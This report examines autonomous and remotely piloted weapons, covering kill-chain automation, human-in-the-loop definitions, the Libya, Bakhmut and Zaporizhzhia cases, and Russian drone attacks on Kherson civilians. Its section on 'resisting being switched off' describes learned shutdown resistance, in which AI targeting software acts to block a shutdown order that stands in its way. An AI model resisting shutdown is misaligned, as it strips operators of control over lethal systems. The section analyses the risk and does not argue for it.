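# Military drones and robots that attack people, and whether weapons should resist being switched off

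## How a drone attack works and who can stop it

An armed drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries a weapon. Some drop a bomb or fire a missile and fly home, while others carry an explosive charge into the target and do not come back. Armed ground robots carry out similar attacks on wheels or tracks. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

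Most of these drones and robots depend on a link, which is the radio, satellite or cable connection between a weapon and its operator. An enemy who breaks the link usually defeats the weapon, so armies have good reason to want weapons that work without one. Designers then have to decide whether the enemy should still be able to stop a weapon that is on its way, and whether its own operator should. The answer depends largely on which parts of the attack a person performs and which are left to software.

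### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". Engineers can automate these steps one at a time, as CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, explained, so it is often hard to say quickly whether a drone is autonomous. Most of these weapons are one of three kinds. In a remotely piloted drone, a human pilot chooses the target over a live link. In a drone with terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, and software steers the drone onto it in the last part of the attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without a further human decision.

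| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Person | Person | Person |
| Navigation | Pilot, usually with an autopilot's help | Pilot or autopilot | Software, within an area that a person has set |
| Search | Pilot watches the video | Pilot watches the video; software may mark candidates | Software scans the sensor data |
| Identification | Person | Person, sometimes with software's help | Software, using a target profile that people prepared |
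| Target choice | Person | Person | Software |
| Final approach | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Detonation | Fuze on impact, or pilot | Fuze on impact, or software | Fuze on impact, or software |

A first-person-view drone is a small drone whose pilot steers by video from its camera. CSIS counts three to six people operating each one: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the charge, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Any of them can delay the attack before launch. After launch, the pilot can still steer the drone away as long as the video comes through. Hills, distance or jamming (drowning out the signal with radio noise) can cut the link, and then most of these drones fall or drift off course.

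Terminal guidance lets a drone keep chasing a selected target after its data connection fails. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could do this, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on the vocabulary of the field. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until its operator or its software finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. The Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classes a weapon with terminal guidance as "semi-autonomous" because a person picked the target. Under the 2012 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets by itself if the link fails. But circumstances can change within seconds of a person's choice, and if a child runs into view after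 the link has failed, nobody can stop the attack.

For the last column, the Israeli Harpy is a good example and an old one, since it dates from the early 1990s. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, works through it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch a Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar, compares what it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar goes quiet, the Harpy breaks off. (So the enemy, at least, has a simple way to stop it.)

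People decided in advance that hostile radars were legitimate targets, put the library together and set how close a match had to be, but they did not examine the particular radar that the weapon hit. Sari argues that judging a type of target legitimate cannot replace judging the particular object. Someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a civilian vehicle. A radar is easier to identify because it transmits. Another Israeli weapon that Sari discusses, the SPICE-250, compares camera images with learned features of a target type, and those features are proxies for the legal criteria. Software that had to recognise a lawful human target would have a harder task, since a person can surrender or be wounded without changing shape very much.

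### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control of a weapon in terms of a "loop" of decisions. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only if a person approves the target. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody supervises the attack after activation. Just Security roughly matches the first category to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its "operator-supervised" ones. The Pentagon still classes supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and attack targets without further human input.

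A weapon with an operator "in the loop" does not begin an attack on a new target until the operator approves it, while a weapon with an operator "on the loop" goes ahead unless the operator intervenes. If the communications link breaks, the first weapon begins no new attacks, but the operator can no longer stop the second.

Even with a perfect link, the supervisor needs time. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second and its software settles on a target 300 metres ahead. The supervisor has ten seconds to notice, look, understand, decide and send the order to stop, and the order must also arrive within that time. The American company Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under a single operator. If one person supervises ten drones and they all find targets at that distance at once, the supervisor has an average of one second for each. The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon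 requires that the operator be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". *Making the Case* (2016), a Human Rights Watch report arguing for a ban, lists ways this can fail: communications break down, the robot acts too fast, or reprogramming it takes a specialist. A supervisor "on the loop" has real control only where someone has shown that the link is reliable and that there is enough time to intervene.

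Manufacturers' labels are not very informative either. Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target. Just Security points out that this puts the operator in the loop, which is stricter control than the marketing described. But such an arrangement depends at least partly on procedure, which an army under pressure can change much faster than it can change a weapon. Because of this, investigators also can't tell what a drone did on a given day just from knowing what its software could do.

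### The dispute over the definition

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, reported in March 2026 that there was still no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon after more than a decade of international talks. Most discussions start from the American definition, a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Another edition of the briefing explains that this definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but this matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

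Much of the argument over the definition has been about whether to include the verb "identify". A United Nations group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and its draft of early 2025 referred to weapons that "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who follow the meetings, described a week of controversy over whether to add "identify". The word was back in the group's December draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* noted its return. Every extra verb adds a task that a person might perform in some token way, and a government could then claim that its weapon falls outside the definition. Sari would go back to two verbs and read "select" as including identification, which seems right given how much identification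 people always do in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has asked states not to weaken or narrow the characterization in the group's latest text.

A more practical disagreement is about how precisely a person must choose the target. Under the American directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks "a particular formation of enemy tanks" that an operator has chosen, but choosing a model of tank is too general. The expert group has moved towards a similar line. In a United Nations transcript of one session, a speaker explains that a weapon remains within the definition if people set only a class of targets and the system determines which members of it to attack. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It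 is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, because a person did choose those tanks, in a sense, but software now has to decide which tanks they are.

Campaigners tend to use a different definition. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020), written for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a treaty ban, defines these weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without "meaningful human control". It excludes missile defence because the target is not human. The Pentagon includes missile defences that can select and engage targets by themselves, though it exempts some supervised ones from its senior review. Two people who agree about what each weapon does can therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already common, because they define the term differently.

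CSIS would instead widen the definition to include the software that merges the drones' sensor feeds and assigns them targets. This has some merit, because a munition that only flies to an assigned point may be carrying out a choice that no person made. The same CSIS paper also shows how the meaning of "autonomous" can shift. It states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The first claim relies on a strict definition, a machine that takes a goal and works out everything else. The Harpy arguably passed the simpler "select and engage" test decades ago. That test is more useful for judging whether a weapon can be stopped, because it identifies the last moment at which a person decided anything.

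### Who might want to stop a weapon

The operator is the obvious person to stop an attack, but needs a working link, a display that shows what the weapon is about to do, enough time, and a weapon that obeys the order. A superior may have reasons to stop the attack that the operator doesn't know about, such as a ceasefire or a report that the target is a school. The superior needs everything the operator needs, and must also know that the attack is under way and have a quick way to reach the operator or the weapon.

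The question of who can stop an attack now also involves the company that supplies the AI. A company can withdraw a model that runs in its own data centre, or refuse an update, but it has no control over a copy on board a drone with no communications link. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out partly over the use of Anthropic's model in fully autonomous weapons. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. This is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations page that carries Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's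 National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also demands "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so the government wants to be able to stop these systems itself while preventing anyone else from doing so.

The enemy can make the weapon harmless without anyone's permission by shooting it down, capturing it, jamming its link, or spoofing it, which means sending a false signal that the weapon accepts as real.

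### Three meanings of "resisting being switched off"

"Resisting being switched off" can mean quite different things, but the most ordinary meaning is protection against enemy interference. In the same directive, the Department of Defense asks for weapons that "resist interference by unauthorized parties" and for clear procedures by which trained operators can deactivate system functions. These requirements are compatible, but engineers have to find a way to distinguish the operator's orders from the enemy's signals and to get those orders through while the enemy is trying to block them.

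A second meaning is that the operator has no channel to the weapon after launch. Jones observed that a fully autonomous weapon could work without any communication network and so would be immune to communication jamming, and also warned of weapons that nobody can control or recall. Both effects come from the lack of a channel. An artillery shell has no channel either, but it usually lands within a minute or two, near a spot that a person picked. A loitering munition looking for its own target may still be in the air when the reasons for launching it no longer apply.

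An enemy may use or block the channel that lets an operator stop a weapon, but removing the channel to prevent this would also remove the operator's control.

In the third meaning, learned shutdown resistance, AI software receives the order to shut down but acts to prevent it, although its designers never intended that. No army would ask for this. Better encryption would not help, because the fault is in the software that receives the order. This is not an obvious worry for a munition like the Harpy, which compares signals with a library. It is a worry for software that plans its own way to a goal, as CSIS hopes future drones will, because a shutdown can keep the software from reaching that goal.

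## Attacks on people by drones that chose their own targets

Most arguments about whether autonomous weapons have already killed people rely on three cases: Libya in 2020, the front near Bakhmut in about 2024, and the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In Libya, United Nations investigators described a weapon that could attack without a link to an operator, but did not describe anyone it killed. Near Bakhmut, a drone maker says that ten autonomous drones killed soldiers, though he was not there. In Zaporizhzhia, three people died and software was probably steering, but it seems to have been searching for propane tanks. It is quite possible that a machine has already chosen a person and killed them, but none of these cases provides solid evidence of it.

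### Libya, 2020

In early 2020 Libya's Government of National Accord, which held Tripoli and had Turkish support, was fighting forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The claim about autonomous weapons comes from two sentences in paragraph 63 of United Nations (2021), a 548-page report by a panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya for the Security Council.

The government's troops went on the offensive on 27 March 2020, and Haftar's forces eventually fell back. According to the panel, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops, as did other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator,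 and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

This wording does not establish that a drone chose its own targets. Because the panel wrote "or", either piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons could have carried out any particular attack, and "remotely engaged" suggests a pilot more than a machine acting alone. A weapon that does not require a connection may still have had one, through which an operator chose the targets. The panel gave no date, place or number of dead for any attack by a Kargu-2, and did not state that an autonomous attack killed anyone.

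Elsewhere in the report, the panel was much more exact about deaths. It recorded that an air strike on the Tripoli military academy on 4 January 2020 killed 30 students, and noted that other sources counted 26. When 17 civilians died at Qasr Bin Ghashir that June, the panel would not name the weapon because its images of the damage were not sharp enough. If such a careful panel had known that a Kargu-2 had killed someone by itself, it would probably have reported the death. But the Kargu-2 passage was meant to show how illegal arms deliveries had changed the war, rather than to record deaths.

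The evidence behind the passage is hard for outsiders to judge. A footnote attributes the account of the campaign to confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, social media commentary and the panel's own work. A recovered Kargu-2 would show that the weapon had reached Libya, which is what an embargo panel needs to know, but it would not show whether a person or software had chosen its last target unless its memory survived.

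People may not have been the main target either. The panel mentions convoys and retreating troops, but it also says that unmanned aircraft and autonomous weapons together defeated the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence system that the United Arab Emirates had delivered to Haftar. Air-defence systems are much easier for software to recognise than soldiers are, and a strike on one can still kill its crew. The panel did not explain whether an operator who was connected to a Kargu-2 could have called it off.

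According to a single confidential source cited in the same paragraph, a jamming system called Koral neutralised Haftar's unmanned combat aircraft and small reconnaissance drones, which needed a link to their operators. Some of his Pantsir crews switched to optical tracking to avoid the jamming, but still lost many of their systems. The campaign showed why an army would need drones that can work through jamming. But the government's side was doing the jamming, and the panel's account of the offensive does not mention any by Haftar's forces, so the government's side may not have needed the Kargu-2's ability to operate without a link.

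### Near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, about 2024

New Scientist reported the second case on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). MariaRosaria Taddeo, a professor at the institute, commented in the article. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), and described a test in which ten quadcopters (drones with four rotors) went to the front to find and attack targets by themselves.

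According to Kokhanovskyy's account on dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to what he calls "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. The drones had no communication link and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area to check the results, which he summed up as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

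If this account is accurate, the case comes closer than either of the others to a machine choosing to kill people. The operators picked an area, and the software could attack whatever it found there, including soldiers. Nobody could have stopped it during the ten-minute flight or the search that followed. If a soldier had surrendered or a medic had arrived in that time, the crew would not have known.

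All of this comes from one drone maker, Kokhanovskyy. He said that a Ukrainian military unit ran the test and that he was not present, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, a Ukrainian news report. Niles notes in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Ukrainian military officials did not respond to the magazine's questions. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), because Ukraine's official position is that it does not field such systems.

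One reason to believe Kokhanovskyy is that his story is not an especially good advertisement. He said that his company had not repeated the trial or ever put the method to wider use, which someone inventing a success would probably have left out. The result was also modest. Ten drones went out and the check found perhaps three targets, so most of the drones found nothing, missed, or attacked something that another drone had already hit. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop.

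The later check is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a pilot who flies over the area can see a body and a burnt truck but usually cannot see what killed the soldier or destroyed the truck. The fighting near Chasiv Yar was heavy enough that artillery or a piloted drone could have done it before or after the test. Settling the question would require recordings from the quadcopters, or at least images of the same ground just before they arrived.

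Even the year of the test is approximate. New Scientist's "two years ago" implies 2024, and Small Wars Journal suggests the middle of that year. Glavnoe's version places the test during counteroffensive operations, which would fit 2023 better, when Ukraine mounted its large counteroffensive around Bakhmut. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision (software that recognises objects in camera images) in March 2024. A test that summer is therefore plausible, but the demonstration does not show that it took place.

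### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew into Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall near a petrol station and exploded. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reports a New York Times investigation whose sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The first official count was two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

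Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes a drone that operators had programmed to fly to a particular petrol station, 14 km from the front line. It was one of about six that flew in together, none of them transmitting radio signals. It navigated by comparing what its camera saw with stored images of the terrain. Close to the station, its software was supposed to find an exact target of a type it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks.

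The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider reported that it failed to get round a building near the station, and that the explosion hit people sheltering by the wall of an apartment block. The machine was choosing an object to attack, and people died because it flew badly. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the software had identified the three victims as targets. The software may not even have picked out a tank yet, since the drone was still approaching when it crashed. A drone flown by a human pilot or heading for set coordinates can also crash into a building.

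The people who planned the attack had already made its worst decision by sending an explosive drone to a civilian petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told the Times that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. The officials said they did not know why. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up a propane tank at the station and might have killed more people than the crash did.

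Whether this counts as an autonomous attack depends on what the "target" was. If it was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software only chose where to hit it, which is not very different from terminal guidance. If it was a propane tank, people set only a class of objects and the software was to choose among them, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) calls the strike "a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting". The Hindustan Times goes further and describes the operators as having sent the drone to an area without designating any target. Salon's description seems better, because one petrol station is a very small area and the planners knew what was in it.

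The distinction doesn't affect whether anyone could have stopped the drone, because the last human decision came at or before launch in either case. The Russian crew could not send it orders. Ukrainian electronic warfare had no control signal to intercept or jam, according to dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia*. Ukrainian forces could still shoot such a drone down, and did so around the time of the strike. Three days after the attack, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) described how an interceptor drone made by General Cherry had brought down an AI-guided Molniya.

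### Wreckage as evidence of autonomy

The Zaporizhzhia case is much stronger than the other two because investigators had physical evidence to examine. *NYT* (2026), in which the independent Russian outlet Meduza summarizes the investigation, lists the investigators' reasons for thinking that the drones flew without pilots. Some of these reasons are much better than others.

The drones carried cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and they transmitted nothing. This more or less rules out a pilot on a radio link. Pilots can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, but the published accounts mention no cable. This evidence does not show that software chose the target, because an older kind of drone flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch and also needs no antenna.

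Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Times that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module alone seems to be weaker evidence than that. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, and a drone could use a computer capable of recognising targets just to follow landmarks.

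The only finding that bears directly on whether a person or the drone chose the target comes from the computer's memory. Its makers had left it unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could examine the terrain images and code it held. They said the code showed the categories of object that the drone was to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that was only navigating would not need that category.

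It is also the finding that outsiders have checked least. Times reporters saw the debris of two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. This independently confirms the hardware, but the account of what was in the memory comes only from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Meduza noticed that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The officials did describe an unencrypted module from the Zaporizhzhia attack, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, so there is no particular reason to suspect that they made it up. Independent experts could settle the matter fairly quickly if Ukraine gave them a copy of the code.

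Investigators may find it harder to identify future attacks as autonomous. The Hindustan Times explained that a drone that attacks by itself and one that only follows a person's choice can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in the software and in whether a person made the final decision. Encryption would hide the software, and a successful explosion may destroy the computer. Small Wars Journal adds that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds. Investigators may then have only a crater and an official denial, without the pilot, video and perhaps intercepted signal that usually exist after a piloted attack.

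Without a drone's memory, investigators would find it about equally hard to disprove a claim that the drone chose its own target and a denial that it did. An army could falsely claim that a pilot had approved the target to hide an autonomous attack, or that the software had made a mistake to escape blame for a massacre.

### Other tests by Russia and Ukraine

Ukrainian officials say Russia's tests in Zaporizhzhia had begun in May. Another Russian drone, the V2U, had raised suspicion before the Molniya did. Salon reports that the V2U is apparently an autonomous drone that Russia fielded in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer in recovered V2Us, and those from late 2025 no longer had external communications equipment. The evidence is roughly the same as in Zaporizhzhia, except that no death has been documented.

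The evidence is weaker for another Russian drone, the MS001, a version of the Shahed attack drone. Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, described it as a machine that finds targets and strikes without outside commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Descriptions like this tend not to distinguish between what a computer is powerful enough to do and what its software did on a particular flight.

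Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that no one has reported deaths from those attacks. Fedorov had earlier announced the first combat use of a "mother drone", a carrier aircraft that releases smaller attack drones behind enemy lines. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered 'mother drone' sees first combat use, minister says* quotes him as saying that AI "independently identifies and selects targets" in that system. He was referring to aircraft, air defences and important infrastructure.

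If Fedorov's words are literally true, Ukraine has used an autonomous weapon in combat. His testimony is arguably better than Kokhanovskyy's, because he is a Ukrainian minister describing a programme he promoted. But officials who promote a weapon have reasons to make it sound advanced, and "selects" could mean that the software picks targets from a list that people prepared. Attacking a parked aircraft also differs from attacking a person, although someone may be working on the aircraft.

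Reports of more recent Ukrainian trials can mislead about how autonomous the drones were. In September 2026 the defence ministry tested systems from seven companies and recommended six of them for purchase, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry describes drones that autonomously detect and strike moving targets on the ground. According to the Hindustan Times, the actual task was to find a moving vehicle with light armour, lock on from 500 metres or more, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry maintains that a human decides to use the technology.

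That could describe terminal guidance or something more. A person chooses the target if the pilot looks at the vehicle the software has found and approves the attack, but the software chooses it if the pilot only switches the system on over a road and waits. A test in which the pilot lets go of the controls measures how well the drone flies and gives little evidence of who chooses the target. The ministry also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Most of those strikes probably used terminal guidance, because both armies now use it routinely. In one such strike in November 2025, which Salon describes, a Ukrainian operator selected what was probably a Russian tank, the link failed, and the drone guided itself the rest of the way.

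There are no reliable counts of drones with autonomous functions, but Salon interprets the reports as showing that they are a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have used. The great majority of people killed by drones in this war died in attacks where a human pilot or planner chose the target.

### The cases compared, and why there have been several "firsts"

| | Libya, 2020 | Near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 |
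|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports it | The panel behind the United Nations report, partly from confidential sources | One drone maker, who was not present | The New York Times, from Ukrainian officials, experts and investigators |
| Physical evidence | The passage cites none for an autonomous attack | None published; a piloted drone later saw bodies and a truck | Wreckage without antennas; a computer with readable memory |
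| Did software choose the target? | Possibly; the panel describes only an ability | Yes, if the account is true | Probably the exact object, at a site that people chose |
| Was the target a person? | Unclear; troops, convoys and air defences | Yes, among other things, if the account is true | Probably not; most likely propane tanks |
| Who died | The panel attributes no death to an autonomous attack | "A couple of soldiers", by one account | Three civilians |
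| Could anyone have called it off? | Unknown | No | No; Ukrainian forces could only try to shoot it down |
| Evidence that software chose the target | Weak | Weak | Moderate to strong |
| Evidence that software chose to attack a person | Weak | Weak | None |

Despite this record, news outlets announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon twice in the summer of 2026. In June, *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported the "first confirmed death", based on Kokhanovskyy's interview. In August, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts believed the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

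These claims are compatible, because one is about soldiers killed by Ukrainian drones and the other is about victims of a Russian drone. Bondar's original statement was even narrower. She called Zaporizhzhia the first *documented* case in which a *Russian* drone with such a system caused *civilian* deaths. Headlines tend to drop these qualifications, so a reader who remembers a first in June wonders how there can be another in August.

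Claims also become firmer as people repeat them. Kokhanovskyy's "a couple of soldiers" became two dead soldiers in Niles's account. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the incident database, goes further and calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing human deaths in combat, although nobody had confirmed it. Two months after the interview, Small Wars Journal was still rightly treating the test as a claim that needed confirmation. Anyone who counts autonomous killings from news stories or incident databases will count this one several times and treat it as more certain than it is.

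Which attack came first also depends on the definition. If a weapon only has to select and attack a target without further human input, the Harpy is a candidate too. Any radar crew killed by a Harpy that had picked the radar as its target may have died long before any of these attacks, and nobody announced such a death as a milestone. A narrower definition requires the software to recognise a human being and attack that person, and the only evidence of that so far is Kokhanovskyy's claim and one ambiguous paragraph about Libya. The first case may also be an attack that nobody outside the unit responsible knows about, since Kokhanovskyy's test, if it happened, stayed out of the press for about two years.

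## Attacks on people by remotely piloted drones and ground robots

Investigators have documented thousands of civilian casualties in Ukraine from short-range drones, most of them flown by a pilot watching live video. In many of these attacks, the link to the drone was working, the victim was visibly a civilian, and the pilot had time to stop but attacked anyway.

### The attacks around Kherson

In November 2022 Ukrainian forces retook the city of Kherson, on the right bank of the Dnipro, and the Russians withdrew to the left bank. From mid-2024 Russian units sent small drones across the river to attack residents. Most were commercial quadcopters that dropped a grenade or another small explosive and flew back.

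Three investigations came out within about a month of each other in 2025. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published *They are hunting us* (2025), and Human Rights Watch published *Hunted From Above* (2025) a few days later. The third, *Deadly Drones* (2025), covered the whole country and came from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which counts civilian casualties.

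| | Commission of Inquiry | Human Rights Watch | UN monitoring mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and period | Kherson city and 16 other places, July 2024 to May 2025 | Two districts of Kherson, June to December 2024 | All of Ukraine, February 2022 to April 2025 |
| Evidence | 91 interviews; over 300 videos, 124 of them matched to a location | 59 interviews; 83 videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military | Site visits and interviews; over 100 videos from Kherson region |
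| Civilian casualties | Almost 150 killed and hundreds injured, from official Ukrainian sources | At least 30 killed and 483 injured in the city, May to mid-December 2024, from the city council | At least 395 killed and 2,635 injured, from the mission's own verification |
| Legal finding | War crimes, and murder as a crime against humanity | War crimes and apparent crimes against humanity | Violations of the laws of war, some of which may be war crimes |

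The casualty figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The mission's figures are the most reliable, because it verified casualties itself.

The best evidence of what the pilots knew is the hundreds of clips from the drones' cameras that Russian Telegram channels posted, which show roughly what the pilots saw. Human Rights Watch compared landmarks in the clips with satellite and street-level images, and checked that no clip had appeared online before. It documented at least 45 apparently deliberate attacks, and matched a witness's account to a video in eight of them.

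One of the eight was the attack on Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old who was cycling to an appointment in September 2024. A drone followed her for nearly 300 metres, then dropped a munition that wounded her in the neck, leg and rib. The video shows the drone behind her for at least 13 seconds, longer than the ten seconds the supervisor had in the earlier example, and this pilot had only one person to watch. In other attacks, according to the Commission, pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive, which probably made the blast deadlier.

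One evening in October 2024, an ambulance crew went to Antonivka, a suburb of Kherson, to help two people injured by a drone. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2025), the press release for the longer report, describes a verified video in which a drone returns to the site of the first attack, hovers over the ambulance and drops a munition towards the people around it. The crew's doctor died. The monitoring mission counted at least 29 drone attacks on ambulances or first responders.

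The clips show that some Russian drone pilots attacked people who were clearly civilians. How common such attacks were is unclear from the clips, because the channels chose what to post and presumably left out flights on which a pilot saw a civilian and turned away.

Some of the other attacks may have been mistakes. The monitoring mission found that soldiers on both sides sometimes used civilian cars, and that some Russian soldiers wore civilian clothes. About two-thirds of the civilians whom drones killed or injured were men, compared with 50 to 55 percent for other weapons in Kherson region, and the mission suspects that pilots assumed men were soldiers. If so, better cameras would not have helped much, because the pilots saw these men well enough but mistook them for soldiers. But attacks on marked ambulances, or on buses driving their usual routes, are hard to explain as mistakes.

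The Telegram channels suggest another explanation. They published maps of a "red zone" around Kherson and announced that any vehicle, or sometimes anything that moved, was a target. The Commission traced links between these channels and Russian units operating in the province, and concluded that the attacks followed a coordinated state policy. The monitoring mission could not establish who ran the channels, but it considered the attacks, including the pilots' failure to cancel them, "consistent with a policy of systematic targeting". A pilot with orders to attack anything that moves applies a cruder test than the Harpy, which must recognise a hostile radar before it attacks.

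Superiors could also have stopped the attacks. They had more than ten months to do so, while clips of the attacks appeared almost daily on a channel with over 50,000 followers. The Commission knew of no attempt by the Russian authorities to halt the attacks. DJI, the Chinese company that made many of the quadcopters, suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and forbade its dealers to sell to either country, but the drones still reached the units.

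By October 2025 the Commission had found the same pattern along more than 300 km of the river, in three provinces, according to a press release from United Nations in Ukraine. Its new report drew on 500 public videos and 226 interviews (Defense News, *Russian drone strikes in Ukraine are war crimes, UN commission says*, 2025). In May the Commission had said only that Russian forces "may have" committed the crime of forcing civilians to leave, but in October it concluded that the Russian authorities had coordinated their actions to drive civilians out (Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, 2025).

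### Russia's response and Ukraine's own attacks

Russia does not recognise the Commission and did not answer its questions about the drones. Human Rights Watch wrote to the Russian government in April 2025 and had received no reply when it finished its report. The Commission's chairman said Russia had ignored 41 of the Commission's appeals since 2022, according to *UN* (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, 2026), an article for the Ukrainian news site Babel. Both Russia and Ukraine deny targeting civilians (Reuters, *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks*, 2026).

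Russia has also accused Ukraine of attacking civilians with drones in the occupied part of Kherson province. The Commission could neither confirm nor rule this out, because Russia gave it no access. The monitoring mission did verify that short-range drones had killed 61 people and injured 282 in occupied territory by April 2025, or 11 percent of its total. Many were in cars and buses, and the vehicles showed no sign of military use in the cases the mission reviewed. In Horlivka, drones hit two public buses within a few hours on 8 December 2024.

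Investigators could not check what Ukrainian pilots had seen because Ukraine had not published footage from occupied territory. The 11 percent figure is therefore probably too low, though outsiders cannot tell by how much. The evidence against the Russian pilots does not depend on that comparison.

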